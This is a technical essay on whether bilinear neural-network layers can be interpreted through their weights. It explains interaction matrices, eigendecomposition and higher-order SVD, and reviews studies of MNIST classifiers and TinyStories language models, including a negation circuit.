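Even one gated neuron may need several descriptions. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded the activations of OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts, separately for each combination of signs of a neuron's two readings. For a neuron in the last layer whose weights concern the word "again", they found no pattern in the texts when both readings were positive or when only the gate reading was negative. When only the other reading was negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The pattern was clearest when both readings were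 negative, where "again" was often the correct or a plausible next word. These activations were small because Swish shrinks the effect of a negative gate reading, so a list of the neuron's largest activations would not have included them.

An activation function can also make weights harder to read. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines a transformer with GELU, a smooth activation function similar to Swish. GELU decreases until its input reaches about −0.75, then increases. About 60 percent of the readings in this model fell in the decreasing part. For those inputs, a token that better matches a neuron's input vector produces a lower activation, which reverses the order an analyst would infer from the weights.

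The choice of activation function can substantially affect how easy a layer is to interpret, which is the best reason to take the worry about bilinear layers seriously. Elhage and colleagues designed SoLU, which multiplies each hidden value by its softmax, so that large values suppress smaller ones. It turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) into four values of ¼. This shrinks features spread over many neurons but largely preserves features on a single neuron. With SoLU, the share of neurons for which a quick look suggested a clear hypothesis rose from 35 to 60 percent, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. If changing the activation function can raise the share that much, removing the function might lower it.

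The same experiment also suggests that counting readable neurons can mislead, because a layer can have more of them and still hide part of what it represents. SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalisation step, which can restore the size of a hidden vector that SoLU has shrunk. However, they found evidence that this step also lets features that are spread over many neurons survive, and that these features become harder to find.

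### Whether a bilinear layer's units are unprivileged

Rotating a bilinear layer's hidden space generally changes the function the layer computes, and if the layer is wide, probably few other sets of hidden units could compute the same function. The argument therefore works only if "not privileged" means that training aligns fewer features with hidden units than it would in a layer with an activation function. There is no direct evidence that bilinear layers lack privileged units in this sense.

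The element-by-element product does favour single coordinates to some extent. If Wx and Vx are both (2, 0, 0, 0), their product is (4, 0, 0, 0), which has length 4. If both are (1, 1, 1, 1), which also has length 2, their product is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the length stays at 2. ReLU would give a vector of length 2 in either case. The product therefore amplifies a signal on one coordinate more than a signal spread over several. *Softmax Linear Units* lists such faster-than-linear growth among the properties that may reduce polysemanticity. However, larger output weights can compensate for the weaker signal, so the incentive to use single coordinates may be slight.

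A related architecture shows that individual units can matter without an activation function. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) builds layers from a large pool of linear neurons. For each input, the layer scores the neurons, selects the eight with the highest scores in each of several parallel channels, and multiplies each selected neuron's linear reading by its score. There is no other nonlinearity. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, this gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.2. Perplexity rose to 20.6 with Swish added to the neurons and to 21.1 with ReLU.

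Schug then studied which neurons a small model selects when it processes children's stories. Similar selections tended to occur on related words. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, and those for the name "Max" included other names. For "wore", he found no close or obviously related match. These results show that a selection step can single out units, but not that each neuron is readable, because he compared whole selections rather than the meanings of single neurons. A plain bilinear layer has no selection step, so every unit contributes to the output unless one of its two readings is zero.

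### What one can do with a single bilinear unit

Hidden unit a of a bilinear layer contributes (w_a · x)(v_a · x)p_a to the output. An analyst can study this unit in two ways that don't require an activation function. The first is to run the model on a body of text, record the product (w_a · x)(v_a · x), and list the inputs that make it largest, as with a SwiGLU neuron. The second is to set the product to zero or to its average and measure the effect on the model.

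Signs need more care because a bilinear layer doesn't suppress negative gate readings. For example, a unit with w_a = p_a = (1, 0) and v_a = (0, 1) adds x₁x₂ to the first coordinate of the output. It adds 10 for the input (2, 5) and subtracts 10 for (2, −5). A SwiGLU neuron with the same vectors would add 9.93 and subtract only 0.07. Two negative readings also give the bilinear unit the same positive value as two positive readings of the same sizes. A list of its largest values may therefore mix two unrelated kinds of text, so keeping a separate list for each combination of signs, as *GLUScope* does, would be sensible.

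The weights also determine which directions affect the unit most. If φ is the angle between w_a and v_a, and x has length 1, the product ranges from −|w_a||v_a| sin²(φ/2) to |w_a||v_a| cos²(φ/2). It is highest when x points midway between w_a and v_a, or in the opposite direction, and lowest when x points midway between one vector and the negative of the other.

The first unit of the report's running example has perpendicular input vectors, w₁ = (1, 1) and v₁ = (1, −1), and computes x₁² − x₂². Among inputs of length 1, the unit reaches its maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and its minimum of −1 at (0, 1) and (0, −1). An input along w₁ gives zero. Someone who tried to name the unit by looking up the words closest to w₁ would find words that don't activate it on their own. This problem would be common if trained bilinear units resemble the neurons in the 12 gated models, because most of those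 neurons have nearly perpendicular input vectors.

The classification by cosine similarity also becomes coarser. Gerstner and Schütze distinguish neurons that reinforce a direction from neurons that remove it, which makes sense because Swish fixes the sign for which the gate is open. In a bilinear unit, reversing both v_a and p_a turns conditional enrichment into conditional depletion without changing what the unit computes. Swapping w_a and v_a doesn't change the computation either. Their six classes therefore reduce to three, in which the output vector resembles both input vectors, one of them or neither. For example, a unit that adds x₁x₂ reinforces a positive x₁ when x₂ is positive and opposes it equally strongly when x₂ is negative, so neither "enrichment" nor "depletion" describes it.

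One advantage of a bilinear unit for this kind of interpretation is that its value changes in proportion to either of its two readings when the other stays fixed. The sign of the fixed reading therefore determines whether a better match raises or lowers the value. GELU, by contrast, decreases over part of its input range.

### What arbitrary units would cost

These procedures are of little use if a different set of units could produce the same outputs. In the running example, the original layer and the alternative with a different second unit both output (5, 1) at x = (2, 1). Setting the second unit to zero changes the output to (3, 3) in the original but to (−15, 21) in the alternative.

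The first unit computes the same function of the input in both versions, so it has the same top inputs and the same description. Only its output vector differs, so ablating it has a different effect in each version. Ablating a unit accurately shows what happens when that unit is removed from a particular set of weights, but the result can't be evidence about the function the layer computes, because that function is the same in both versions.

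Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) report in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* that removing a very small class of neurons makes a language model collapse, which they connect with the neurons' role in telling similar inputs apart. In a layer with arbitrary units, a result like this might disappear after a change of weights that left every output the same. The analyst would have to repeat the ablation for each equivalent set of units, or find a quantity that is the same for all of them.

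Labels would also fail to carry over between training runs if the runs learned the same function but divided it into different units. This would be a loss only if labels carried over in ordinary networks, and the evidence for that is mixed. Brown and colleagues found poor agreement between the neurons of separately trained image networks, all of which had activation functions. Statistics about whole layers seem more stable. The 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze studied all have many conditional enrichment neurons in their early-middle layers.

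Automated description methods would still run on a layer without privileged units, so the problem is easy to miss. A language model can propose a description for any quantity that varies with the text, and a second model can check how well the description predicts that quantity. A unit that computes x₁² and one that computes ½(x₁ + x₂)² might both pass this check, even if the layer's only output is x₁² + x₂² and the choice between them is an accident of training. A high score shows that the description fits the unit, but not that the unit was worth describing. A researcher would also have to check that similar units recur in other training runs, or that no other set of units gives the same function.

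## The case that the weights make the hidden basis irrelevant

For any output direction u, a bilinear layer's output along u equals xᵀQ_u x, where x is the input and the symmetric matrix Q_u is called the interaction matrix. All bilinear layers that compute the same function have the same interaction matrices, whereas labels and ablations of hidden units can depend on which of several equivalent sets of units training happened to produce. The opposing view is that an analyst can therefore work with the interaction matrices and ignore the hidden units.

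### From hidden units to one matrix

A hidden unit's value is the product of its two readings, (w_a · x)(v_a · x). Multiplying this out gives a term for every pair of input coordinates, and the matrix w_a v_aᵀ contains the coefficients, so the value equals xᵀ(w_a v_aᵀ)x. In the running example, the second unit has w₂ = (1, −3) and v₂ = (0, −2), so its matrix has rows (0, −2) and (0, 6). At x = (2, 1), the unit's value is −2 × 2 × 1 + 6 × 1 × 1 = 2, the same as before.

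As with the three-way array of weights, only the sum of the two off-diagonal entries affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average gives a symmetric matrix with rows (0, −1) and (−1, 6), which computes the same function. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part A, for which Aᵀ = −A. Because xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, which is −xᵀAx, so it is zero. Therefore only the symmetric part, ½(w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ), affects the unit's value.

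Unit a contributes to the output along u with weight p_a · u. Adding up the units gives

Q_u = Σₐ (p_a · u) ½(w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ).

For the first output of the running example, u = (1, 0) and both hidden units have weight 1. The first unit's symmetric matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), so Q_u has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Its entries are the coefficients of x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 5x₂², with the coefficient of x₁x₂ split between two entries. The formula also works when u isn't a coordinate direction. For u = (1, 1), the second unit has weight 0, and the formula gives 2x₁² − 2x₂², the sum of the two outputs.

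### Why the choice of units drops out

The formula for Q_u includes the hidden units, but Q_u depends only on the function the layer computes. To prove this, let f(x) = xᵀQ_u x be the output along u. The entries Q_ij and Q_ji both multiply x_i x_j, so differentiating f with respect to x_i and then x_j gives Q_ij + Q_ji, which equals 2Q_ij because Q_u is symmetric. The interaction matrix Q_u is therefore half the matrix of second derivatives of f. Since derivatives depend only on the function, two bilinear layers that compute the same function have the same interaction matrix for every output direction, even if they have different numbers of hidden units. Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MLPs*, give the rule for polynomials whose terms all have degree k, with k! in place of 2.

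The running example can also be written with the units (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and 2x₁(3x₁ − x₂) and the output vectors (−5, 7) and (1, −1). The interaction matrix for the first output is then −5 times the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), plus the matrix with rows (6, −1) and (−1, 0). The sum has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5), the same as in the original.

An analyst could even find the interaction matrices without seeing the weights. If e_i is the input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, then Q_ii = f(e_i), and Q_ij = ½(f(e_i + e_j) − f(e_i) − f(e_j)) when i ≠ j. In the running example, the first output is 1 at (1, 0), 5 at (0, 1) and 4 at (1, 1), so the off-diagonal entry is ½(4 − 1 − 5) = −1. For a layer with 768 inputs, the outputs at 295,296 such points would determine every interaction matrix. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same principle, called polarisation, for polynomials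 of any degree.

The proof requires the two layers to agree on all inputs, not only on those in the data. For example, x₁x₂ and x₁² agree whenever x₁ = x₂, but they have different interaction matrices. If the two coordinates were always equal in training, the matrices would give different outputs only on inputs the model had never received.

### Two layers that compute x₁x₂

The function x₁x₂ shows how different two equivalent sets of units can look. One layer computes it with a single unit that has input vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weight 1. Another layer uses two units that each square a reading, with output weights ¼ and −¼:

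x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

For the input (3, 1), the product unit has the value 3. The squared units have the values 16 and 4, so the second layer outputs 4 − 1, which is also 3. Someone who studied the units would describe the first layer as detecting x₁ and x₂ together, and the second as measuring their sum and difference.

Both layers have the interaction matrix with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only scales or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative if the direction reverses. This matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The squared projections of the input (3, 1) onto them are 8 and 2, so the output is again ½ × 8 − ½ × 2 = 3.

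The eigenvalues also determine how many units a layer needs. Arefin and colleagues prove that a layer of squared units needs one unit for each nonzero eigenvalue of Q_u. A layer of products needs only as many units as there are positive or negative eigenvalues, whichever number is larger, because one product can supply one positive and one negative eigenvalue. This is why x₁x₂ takes two squares but only one product. The matrix for the first output of the running example has two positive eigenvalues, about 5.24 and 0.76, so that output needs two units of either kind. The matrix for the second output has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so a single product could compute it.

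When Arefin and colleagues trained small layers on quadratic functions of eight inputs, the error fell to almost zero at the predicted number of units and stayed high with one fewer. Their formula covers a single output direction, and a layer with many outputs may need more units. But for any one output direction in a layer with 4,096 inputs, Q_u has at most 4,096 nonzero eigenvalues, so 4,096 or fewer squares can replace the contributions of 11,008 hidden units.

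### Three ways to analyse the matrices

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce and colleagues describe three analyses, which differ in what the analyst has to know beforehand.

| Analysis | What the analyst supplies | What the weights provide |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interactions | Input features and output features | The strength of each interaction between two input features, for each output feature |
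| Eigendecomposition | An output direction | Perpendicular input directions, each with an eigenvalue |
| Higher-order singular value decomposition (SVD) | Nothing | Output directions in order of size, each with an interaction matrix |

**Direct interactions.** Suppose the input is a sum of features f_b in amounts z_b. Substituting this sum into xᵀQ_u x gives

Σ_b Σ_c z_b z_c (f_bᵀQ_u f_c).

The number in brackets is how strongly features b and c interact to produce the output along u. The features don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than dimensions, so superposition doesn't prevent this calculation. In the layer that computes x₁x₂, for example, let the features be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The input (3, 1) is twice the first feature plus the third. The first feature's interaction with itself is 0, the third's is 1, and their interaction with each other is ½, which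 the sum counts twice. The output is 0 × 4 + 1 × 1 + 2 × ½ × 2 = 3. But the same input is also three times the first feature plus the second, which gives the same output but a different explanation, so the analyst needs a reason to prefer one set of features.

Pearce and colleagues take the features from SAEs trained on the layer's inputs and outputs. In their smallest language model, x has 512 coordinates, and each dictionary has 2,048 directions, of which 30 are active at a time. Each output feature therefore has about 2.1 million possible interactions, but only 465 can be active at any one position in a text. This step is inexact because an SAE only approximates its input, and the part it misses also interacts with every feature.

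In a transformer with only one layer, the features can come from the model's own weights. The bilinear layer receives the sum of the current token's embedding and the attention heads' outputs. Each product in the layer multiplies two linear readings of this sum, so Sharkey expands the layer's output into interactions between two embeddings, between an embedding and a head, and between two heads. *Weight-based Decomposition* uses this expansion to calculate how an earlier token, carried forward by one head, interacts with the current token to make a particular next token more likely. It takes u to be the direction the model uses to score that next token.

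**Eigendecomposition.** If the analyst has only an output direction, the eigenvectors of Q_u supply the input directions. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. With eigenvectors e_i of length 1 and eigenvalues λ_i, the output along u is

Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ · x)².

Each eigenvector contributes separately, so there are no interactions to track. For the first output of the running example, the eigenvectors are about (0.23, −0.97), with eigenvalue 5.24, and (0.97, 0.23), with eigenvalue 0.76. At x = (2, 1), they contribute 1.38 and 3.62, which add up to 5.

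To shorten the description, an analyst can keep only the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. This gives the closest matrix to Q_u with that many nonzero eigenvalues, but another such matrix may give a closer output. In the example, dropping the smaller eigenvalue would remove 3.62 of the 5, because the input (2, 1) is nearly parallel to the corresponding eigenvector. Eigenvalues measure importance well only if inputs are spread roughly evenly over directions. In some of its figures, *Weight-based Decomposition* orders eigenvectors by their average contribution instead, which requires running the model on data.

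Eigenvectors can also hide a simple structure. If x₁ and x₂ are meaningful features, "x₁ times x₂" is the natural description of the layer in the previous example. Its eigenvectors describe the same function in terms of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, because they have to diagonalise the matrix. An analyst could see the product immediately from the direct interactions between features, but only if they already knew the features.

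If no features are known, Pearce and colleagues use higher-order SVD. They flatten the interaction matrix of each output coordinate into a row, stack the rows, and apply an ordinary singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular output directions in order of size, each with its own interaction matrix, which the analyst can break down into eigenvectors as before.

In the running example, the rows are (1, −1, −1, 5) and (1, 1, 1, −7). The direction of about (0.58, −0.81), roughly a difference between the two outputs, accounts for 97 percent of the sum of the squared entries. Along this direction, the layer computes −0.23x₁² − 2.79x₁x₂ + 8.60x₂², where x₂² has the largest coefficient. Along the other direction, about (0.81, 0.58), it computes 1.40x₁² − 0.45x₁x₂ − 0.04x₂², which is mostly x₁².

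For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the stacked table would have about 69 billion entries. An analyst can find the output directions without building the table, because they depend only on the sums of products between its rows. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare models using a formula that calculates such sums from W, V and P with ordinary matrix products. The analyst can then calculate each interaction matrix as needed.

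### Layers with biases

Many layers add biases b and c to their projections, making the hidden values (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c). The same analysis applies if the analyst appends a 1 to the input and appends b to W and c to V as extra columns. The interaction matrix then gains one row and one column, which contain the linear and constant terms.

For example, a unit that computes (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2) has the interaction matrix with rows (0, ½, 1), (½, 0, ½) and (1, ½, 2). At (3, 1), both the unit and the matrix give 12. The function still determines the whole matrix. Its value and first derivatives at x = 0 give the extra third row and column, and its second derivatives give the other entries.

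Without biases, a bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x, so it cannot compute a linear function such as x₁. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because omitting them did not reduce performance. They point out that a bias in a bilinear layer adds both a constant and a linear term.

### Pairs of features instead of all features at once

Sharkey's 2023 argument for bilinear layers concerns how a layer builds output features from input features. In a linear layer, each input feature contributes independently of the others. In a bilinear layer, the output is a sum of contributions from pairs of features (including each feature paired with itself), so an analyst can study the pairs separately and add the results. In a ReLU layer, according to Sharkey, one feature's contribution can depend on all the others in a way that does not break down into such a sum.

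Suppose z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the amounts of three features, a ReLU unit computes max(0, z₁ + z₂ − z₃), and a bilinear unit computes (z₁ + z₂ − z₃)². The interaction between the first two features is the effect of adding one unit of both together, minus the effects of adding each one alone. The following table gives this interaction for different amounts of the third feature when the first two start at zero.

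| Amount of the third feature | Interaction in the ReLU unit | Interaction in the bilinear unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

In the bilinear unit, the interaction between the first two features is always 2, so an analyst can record it once. In the ReLU unit, those features interact only when the third is present in a suitable amount. With 30 active features, a quadratic function has at most 465 interactions, whereas a function that mixes features without restriction could need about a billion terms, one for each subset. ReLU layers have too few weights to be that unrestricted, but their interactions can involve more than two features.

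Sharkey also argues that analyzing a ReLU layer is circular. He describes the layer as multiplying each coordinate of Wx by 0 or 1, and says that finding these factors already requires running the nonlinear computation. This overstates the problem for a single unit, whose factor is 1 exactly when w_a · x is positive, and the difficulty comes from combining many units.

A ReLU layer's output along u is Σₐ (p_a · u) max(0, w_a · x). Within one of the regions described earlier, this output is the dot product of x with a single vector, the weighted sum of the input vectors of the units that are on. The ReLU layer in the running example has four such vectors for its first output: (2, −2) when both units are on, (1, 1) or (1, −3) when only one is, and (0, 0) when neither is. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 units in general position has more than 10⁷⁰⁰ combinations of active units.

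No single matrix can replace the units of a ReLU layer. The second derivatives of a bilinear layer describe it completely, but those of a ReLU layer are zero wherever they exist, because all of its nonlinearity is at the boundaries between linear regions. ReGLU, a gated layer that applies ReLU to one of its two projections, is an intermediate case. Arefin and colleagues show that each of its outputs has a separate interaction matrix for every combination of open gates.

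### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that hidden units are irrelevant requires more than the algebra: the interaction matrices must describe the layer exactly, the analyst must want an exact description of the function, and a person must be able to understand the matrices.

The description is exact, as the proof shows, but only for one layer at a time and only if the analyst keeps all of it. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million eigenvectors in total, so in practice an analyst has to discard most of them. Stacking layers also raises the degree of the polynomial. Two bilinear layers can produce products of four inputs, and n layers can produce products of 2ⁿ inputs. *Weight-based Decomposition* handles this by using each eigenvector of one layer as an output direction for the layer before it. The number of eigenvectors then grows exponentially with depth,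 and Pearce and colleagues doubt that the method will scale to large models without improvements. Attention is another obstacle because the usual softmax is not a polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replaced it with a product of two linear attention patterns to keep their language model polynomial.

Whether a description of the function is enough depends on the purpose. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that a comparison of two models should not depend on whether a mechanism occupies one neuron or many. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a model will do with a given input, but less so for someone who wants to predict how the model will change, because training acts on the weights. If further training halved one output weight, the layer with a single product unit would compute ½x₁x₂, but the layer with two squares might compute ⅛(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The two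 layers had the same interaction matrix before the change, so no one could have predicted the difference from that matrix alone.

The assumption that needs evidence is that a person can understand the matrices. Sharkey openly makes a related assumption, that people can interpret linear maps of almost any size, since otherwise even a large linear regression would be beyond mechanistic interpretability. But an interaction matrix is harder to understand than a linear regression on the same inputs, because it has a coefficient for every pair of inputs. Sharkey leaves it to future experiments to determine whether people can understand how bilinear layers construct features.

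Algebra cannot settle this, because a layer with random weights also has exact interaction matrices, perpendicular eigenvectors and a higher-order SVD, all of them uninformative. If a trained layer's matrices are readable, training must have given them structure that random matrices lack, such as a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest, with eigenvectors that correspond to something recognisable in the data. There has been little research on such structure so far. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts only three substantive works on interpretability.

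## What reading the weights has shown in trained models

Almost all the evidence on whether training gives interaction matrices a readable structure comes from small models that researchers built with bilinear layers to study this question. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) calls starting from such a model "an unconventional design choice", so few existing models can be studied this way.

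### Ten eigenvectors per digit

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Their standard classifier has a linear embedding, a bilinear layer with 300 inputs and 300 hidden units, and a linear output with one direction for each digit. Taking a digit's output direction as u gives an interaction matrix for that digit, with 300 eigenvectors. The embedding weights turn each eigenvector into an image.

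Keeping only the ten eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues for each digit lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent. These classifiers are right about 98 percent of the time, so 100 of the 3,000 eigenvectors account for nearly all of their performance. The eigenvalues of random matrices are much less concentrated. In a symmetric 300 × 300 matrix of independent random entries, the ten eigenvalues largest in absolute value contribute only about 12 percent of the sum of all the squared eigenvalues.

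However, MNIST is an easy test. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that even linear models can solve it, so a good classifier may need only a few patterns per digit, whatever its architecture.

Many of the leading eigenvectors look like parts of digits. In a follow-up paper, Pearce and colleagues describe those for the digit 5. The two with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Those with negative eigenvalues mostly respond to features that suggest the image is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In a classifier for pictures of clothing, the leading eigenvectors respond to edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. These descriptions are the researchers' own impressions, which are weaker evidence than a blinded test like the one Elhage and colleagues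 ran on neurons.

A single eigenvector can also be misleading. The three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect the top negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this effect. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 has strokes of one slope in its positive part and of a different slope in its negative part. The eigenvector is mildly polysemantic because the layer squares the projection, so an image that matches either part activates it.

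They also decomposed a classifier with two bilinear layers. In the second layer, each digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue. They used the two corresponding eigenvectors as output directions for the first layer, and found that the positive one traced back to sharp, digit-specific lines and the negative one to vague shapes of the same digit. They suggest that the negative part helps the classifier reject images that only roughly resemble the digit, which is a plausible hypothesis based on looking at the eigenvectors.

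The cosine similarity between the top eigenvectors of separate training runs, given earlier as 0.8 to 0.9, generally rises with model size. Even a model a tenth as wide as the standard one has eigenvectors with a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 to the standard model's top ones. Two random directions in the 784-pixel space would typically have a similarity of about 0.04, but that baseline is too low because all the digits occupy the middle of the image.

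### Noise, overfitting and adversarial masks

The eigenvectors were readable only when training included regularisation (measures that discourage a model from fitting accidents of its training data). Without it, they were noisy and had large values near the edges of the image, where pixels are rarely on. Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the input of every layer during training, which removed those values and raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 percent. Adding weight decay as well made the eigenvectors even cleaner but returned accuracy to its original level. Two models can therefore be equally accurate while one is much easier to read.

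The follow-up paper is inconsistent about why noise helps. Its main text says that more noise leads to fewer important eigenvalues. An appendix measures how many are important by dividing the square of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues by the sum of their squares, which gives k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. By this measure, noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it. The appendix is better evidence because it measures the number directly. If it is right, noise makes each eigenvector easier to recognise but leaves more of them to examine.

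An eigenvector can look ugly and still accurately describe what a classifier has learned. If a classifier has overfitted to pixels at the edge of the image, its eigenvectors should show those pixels. Pearce and colleagues confirmed this with an attack on an unregularised classifier. They used one of its eigenvectors to construct a mask covering only edge pixels that are active in less than 1 percent of images. Adding the mask to other images made the classifier mistake them for the digit the researchers had chosen.

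They built similar masks for a classifier trained with noise. Adding an eigenvector to an image would also activate other eigenvectors that overlap with it, so they calculated a mask that has a dot product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other nine in a set of ten. For example, if two eigenvectors from different digits are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the mask for the first is (1, −0.75). The masks lowered accuracy significantly more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled.

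The attack is the strongest evidence from the image classifiers. The researchers derived the masks from the weights without running the model, so the attack tests a prediction, unlike a judgement that an eigenvector looks like a 5.

### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

A researcher who already knows the right answer can check an interpretation against it. In 2023, Stephen Casper challenged others to work out the rule behind an image classifier's labels. The classifier answered "true" if an MNIST image closely resembled a particular image of a 1 or that image's negative. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge with a combination of methods that required the original dataset and a hint.

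Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to Casper's network, which isn't bilinear, so they trained a bilinear classifier on the same task. They took the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs as u. The interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target image. That eigenvector was enough to perform the task. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues sharpened the decision using accidental patterns in the training data, and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

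A four-pixel example shows why one eigenvector is enough. Let the target be (1, 1, 0, 0) and its negative (0, 0, 1, 1). The direction (1, 1, −1, −1) has a dot product of 2 with the target and −2 with the negative, both of which square to 4. An image that matches half of each, such as (1, 0, 1, 0), gives zero. The hidden rule is therefore close to a single squared projection with a threshold, which is the simplest function a bilinear layer can compute. The classifier needed bias terms to learn the threshold. Without them, it relied on other quadratic patterns that generalised poorly.

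The experiment shows that an eigenvector can reveal a rule that suits the architecture, but not that the method would have solved the original challenge. Retraining requires the labelled data and may produce a network that computes the same labels differently.

### Word patterns in a one-layer language model

Language is a harder case because there are thousands of output directions and eigenvectors can't be viewed as pictures. Pearce and colleagues started by training a single-layer transformer with 22 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

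Some patterns were visible directly in the weights, as interactions between the current word and an earlier one carried forward by an attention head. When the model predicts a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one head combine a verb such as "say" or "whisper" with a comma or colon. Here the input directions stand for known words, so the analyst doesn't have to interpret them.

Interpreting the eigenvectors required more choices. For the "swim" output direction, the leading eigenvectors captured grammar that applies to any verb, so the researchers subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb". One of the resulting positive eigenvectors responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and a negative one responded to water in other settings, such as rain and baths. The largest positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to" and to putting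 on clothes, a combination that makes sense only because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit". The largest negative one suppressed "swim" near words related to swimming, perhaps correcting a cruder prediction from the attention heads.

Researchers computed these eigenvectors from the weights, but described them using the text that activated them most, as analysts do for neurons. The interpretations therefore still depended on data, even though the choice of directions did not.

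### The negation circuit

The most detailed example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories. Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on its activations and used the SAE features as input and output directions for the fourth bilinear layer. One output feature is active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Another does the same for negative words such as "bad". The two directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

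For the output feature that promotes positive words, input features for negative sentiment interact strongly with features for negation, while neither kind interacts much with itself, so both must be present to produce the output, as in "not bad". The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues far larger than the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue, so the contributions no longer cancel.

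This is nearly the same structure as in the earlier example of x₁x₂, whose eigenvalues are ½ and −½. If p and q are the input's projections onto the two eigenvectors, their contribution is

0.62p² − 0.66q² = (0.79p + 0.81q)(0.79p − 0.81q).

A single hidden unit could compute this product using two almost perpendicular input vectors, with a cosine similarity of −0.03. "Sentiment times negation" is therefore a simpler description than two squared projections. Pearce and colleagues describe the circuit through SAE features and eigenvectors, so it is unknown whether the trained model computes the product in one hidden unit or across many.

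The two eigenvectors approximate the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 at large activations. A correlation of 0.66 leaves about 56 percent of the variance unexplained. The circuit shows that an intelligible nonlinear computation can be found in the weights of a language model, but Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked it, so it isn't evidence of how common such computations are.

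### How many features have a simple matrix

The same paper also tested how well a few eigenvectors approximate SAE features in general. The test covered the TinyStories model and two larger models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. For each model, the paper reports the correlation between a feature's activation and its approximation at a layer about two thirds of the way through, using only inputs on which the feature was active.

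One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. This is much more concentrated than expected for a random matrix with hundreds of eigenvectors. The pattern held in all three models.

Testing only on active inputs makes the result look better. An approximation could be accurate whenever a feature is active but also produce large values on many inputs where the feature is inactive. Its correlation would be high, but an analyst who relied on it would often predict the feature wrongly. Pearce and colleagues report that correlations are generally lower on inactive inputs, which they attribute to noise. The test also measures only how few eigenvectors are needed to approximate a feature, not whether anyone can say what those eigenvectors represent.

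The result also depends heavily on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated the SAEs' features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Share of model performance recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
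| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The mean correlation more than tripled, while the usual measures of SAE quality barely changed. The bilinear layer was the same throughout, so the increase must come from the directions the SAEs learned.

A layer with ten outputs, y₁ = x₁² to y₁₀ = x₁₀², shows how this can happen. Along the direction of any one output, the interaction matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so one eigenvector describes the output exactly. Along the direction that adds all ten outputs, the matrix has ten equal eigenvalues, and one eigenvector accounts for only a tenth of their total, so the description is no longer short.

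The most favourable interpretation is that longer training brings an SAE's directions closer to the ones the layer uses. If so, the number of important eigenvalues could serve as a test, based on the model's weights, of whether an SAE has found good features. This is a hypothesis, because nobody has shown that features with simpler matrices are also more meaningful. The correlation was still rising at the longest training time, so the best achievable value is unknown.

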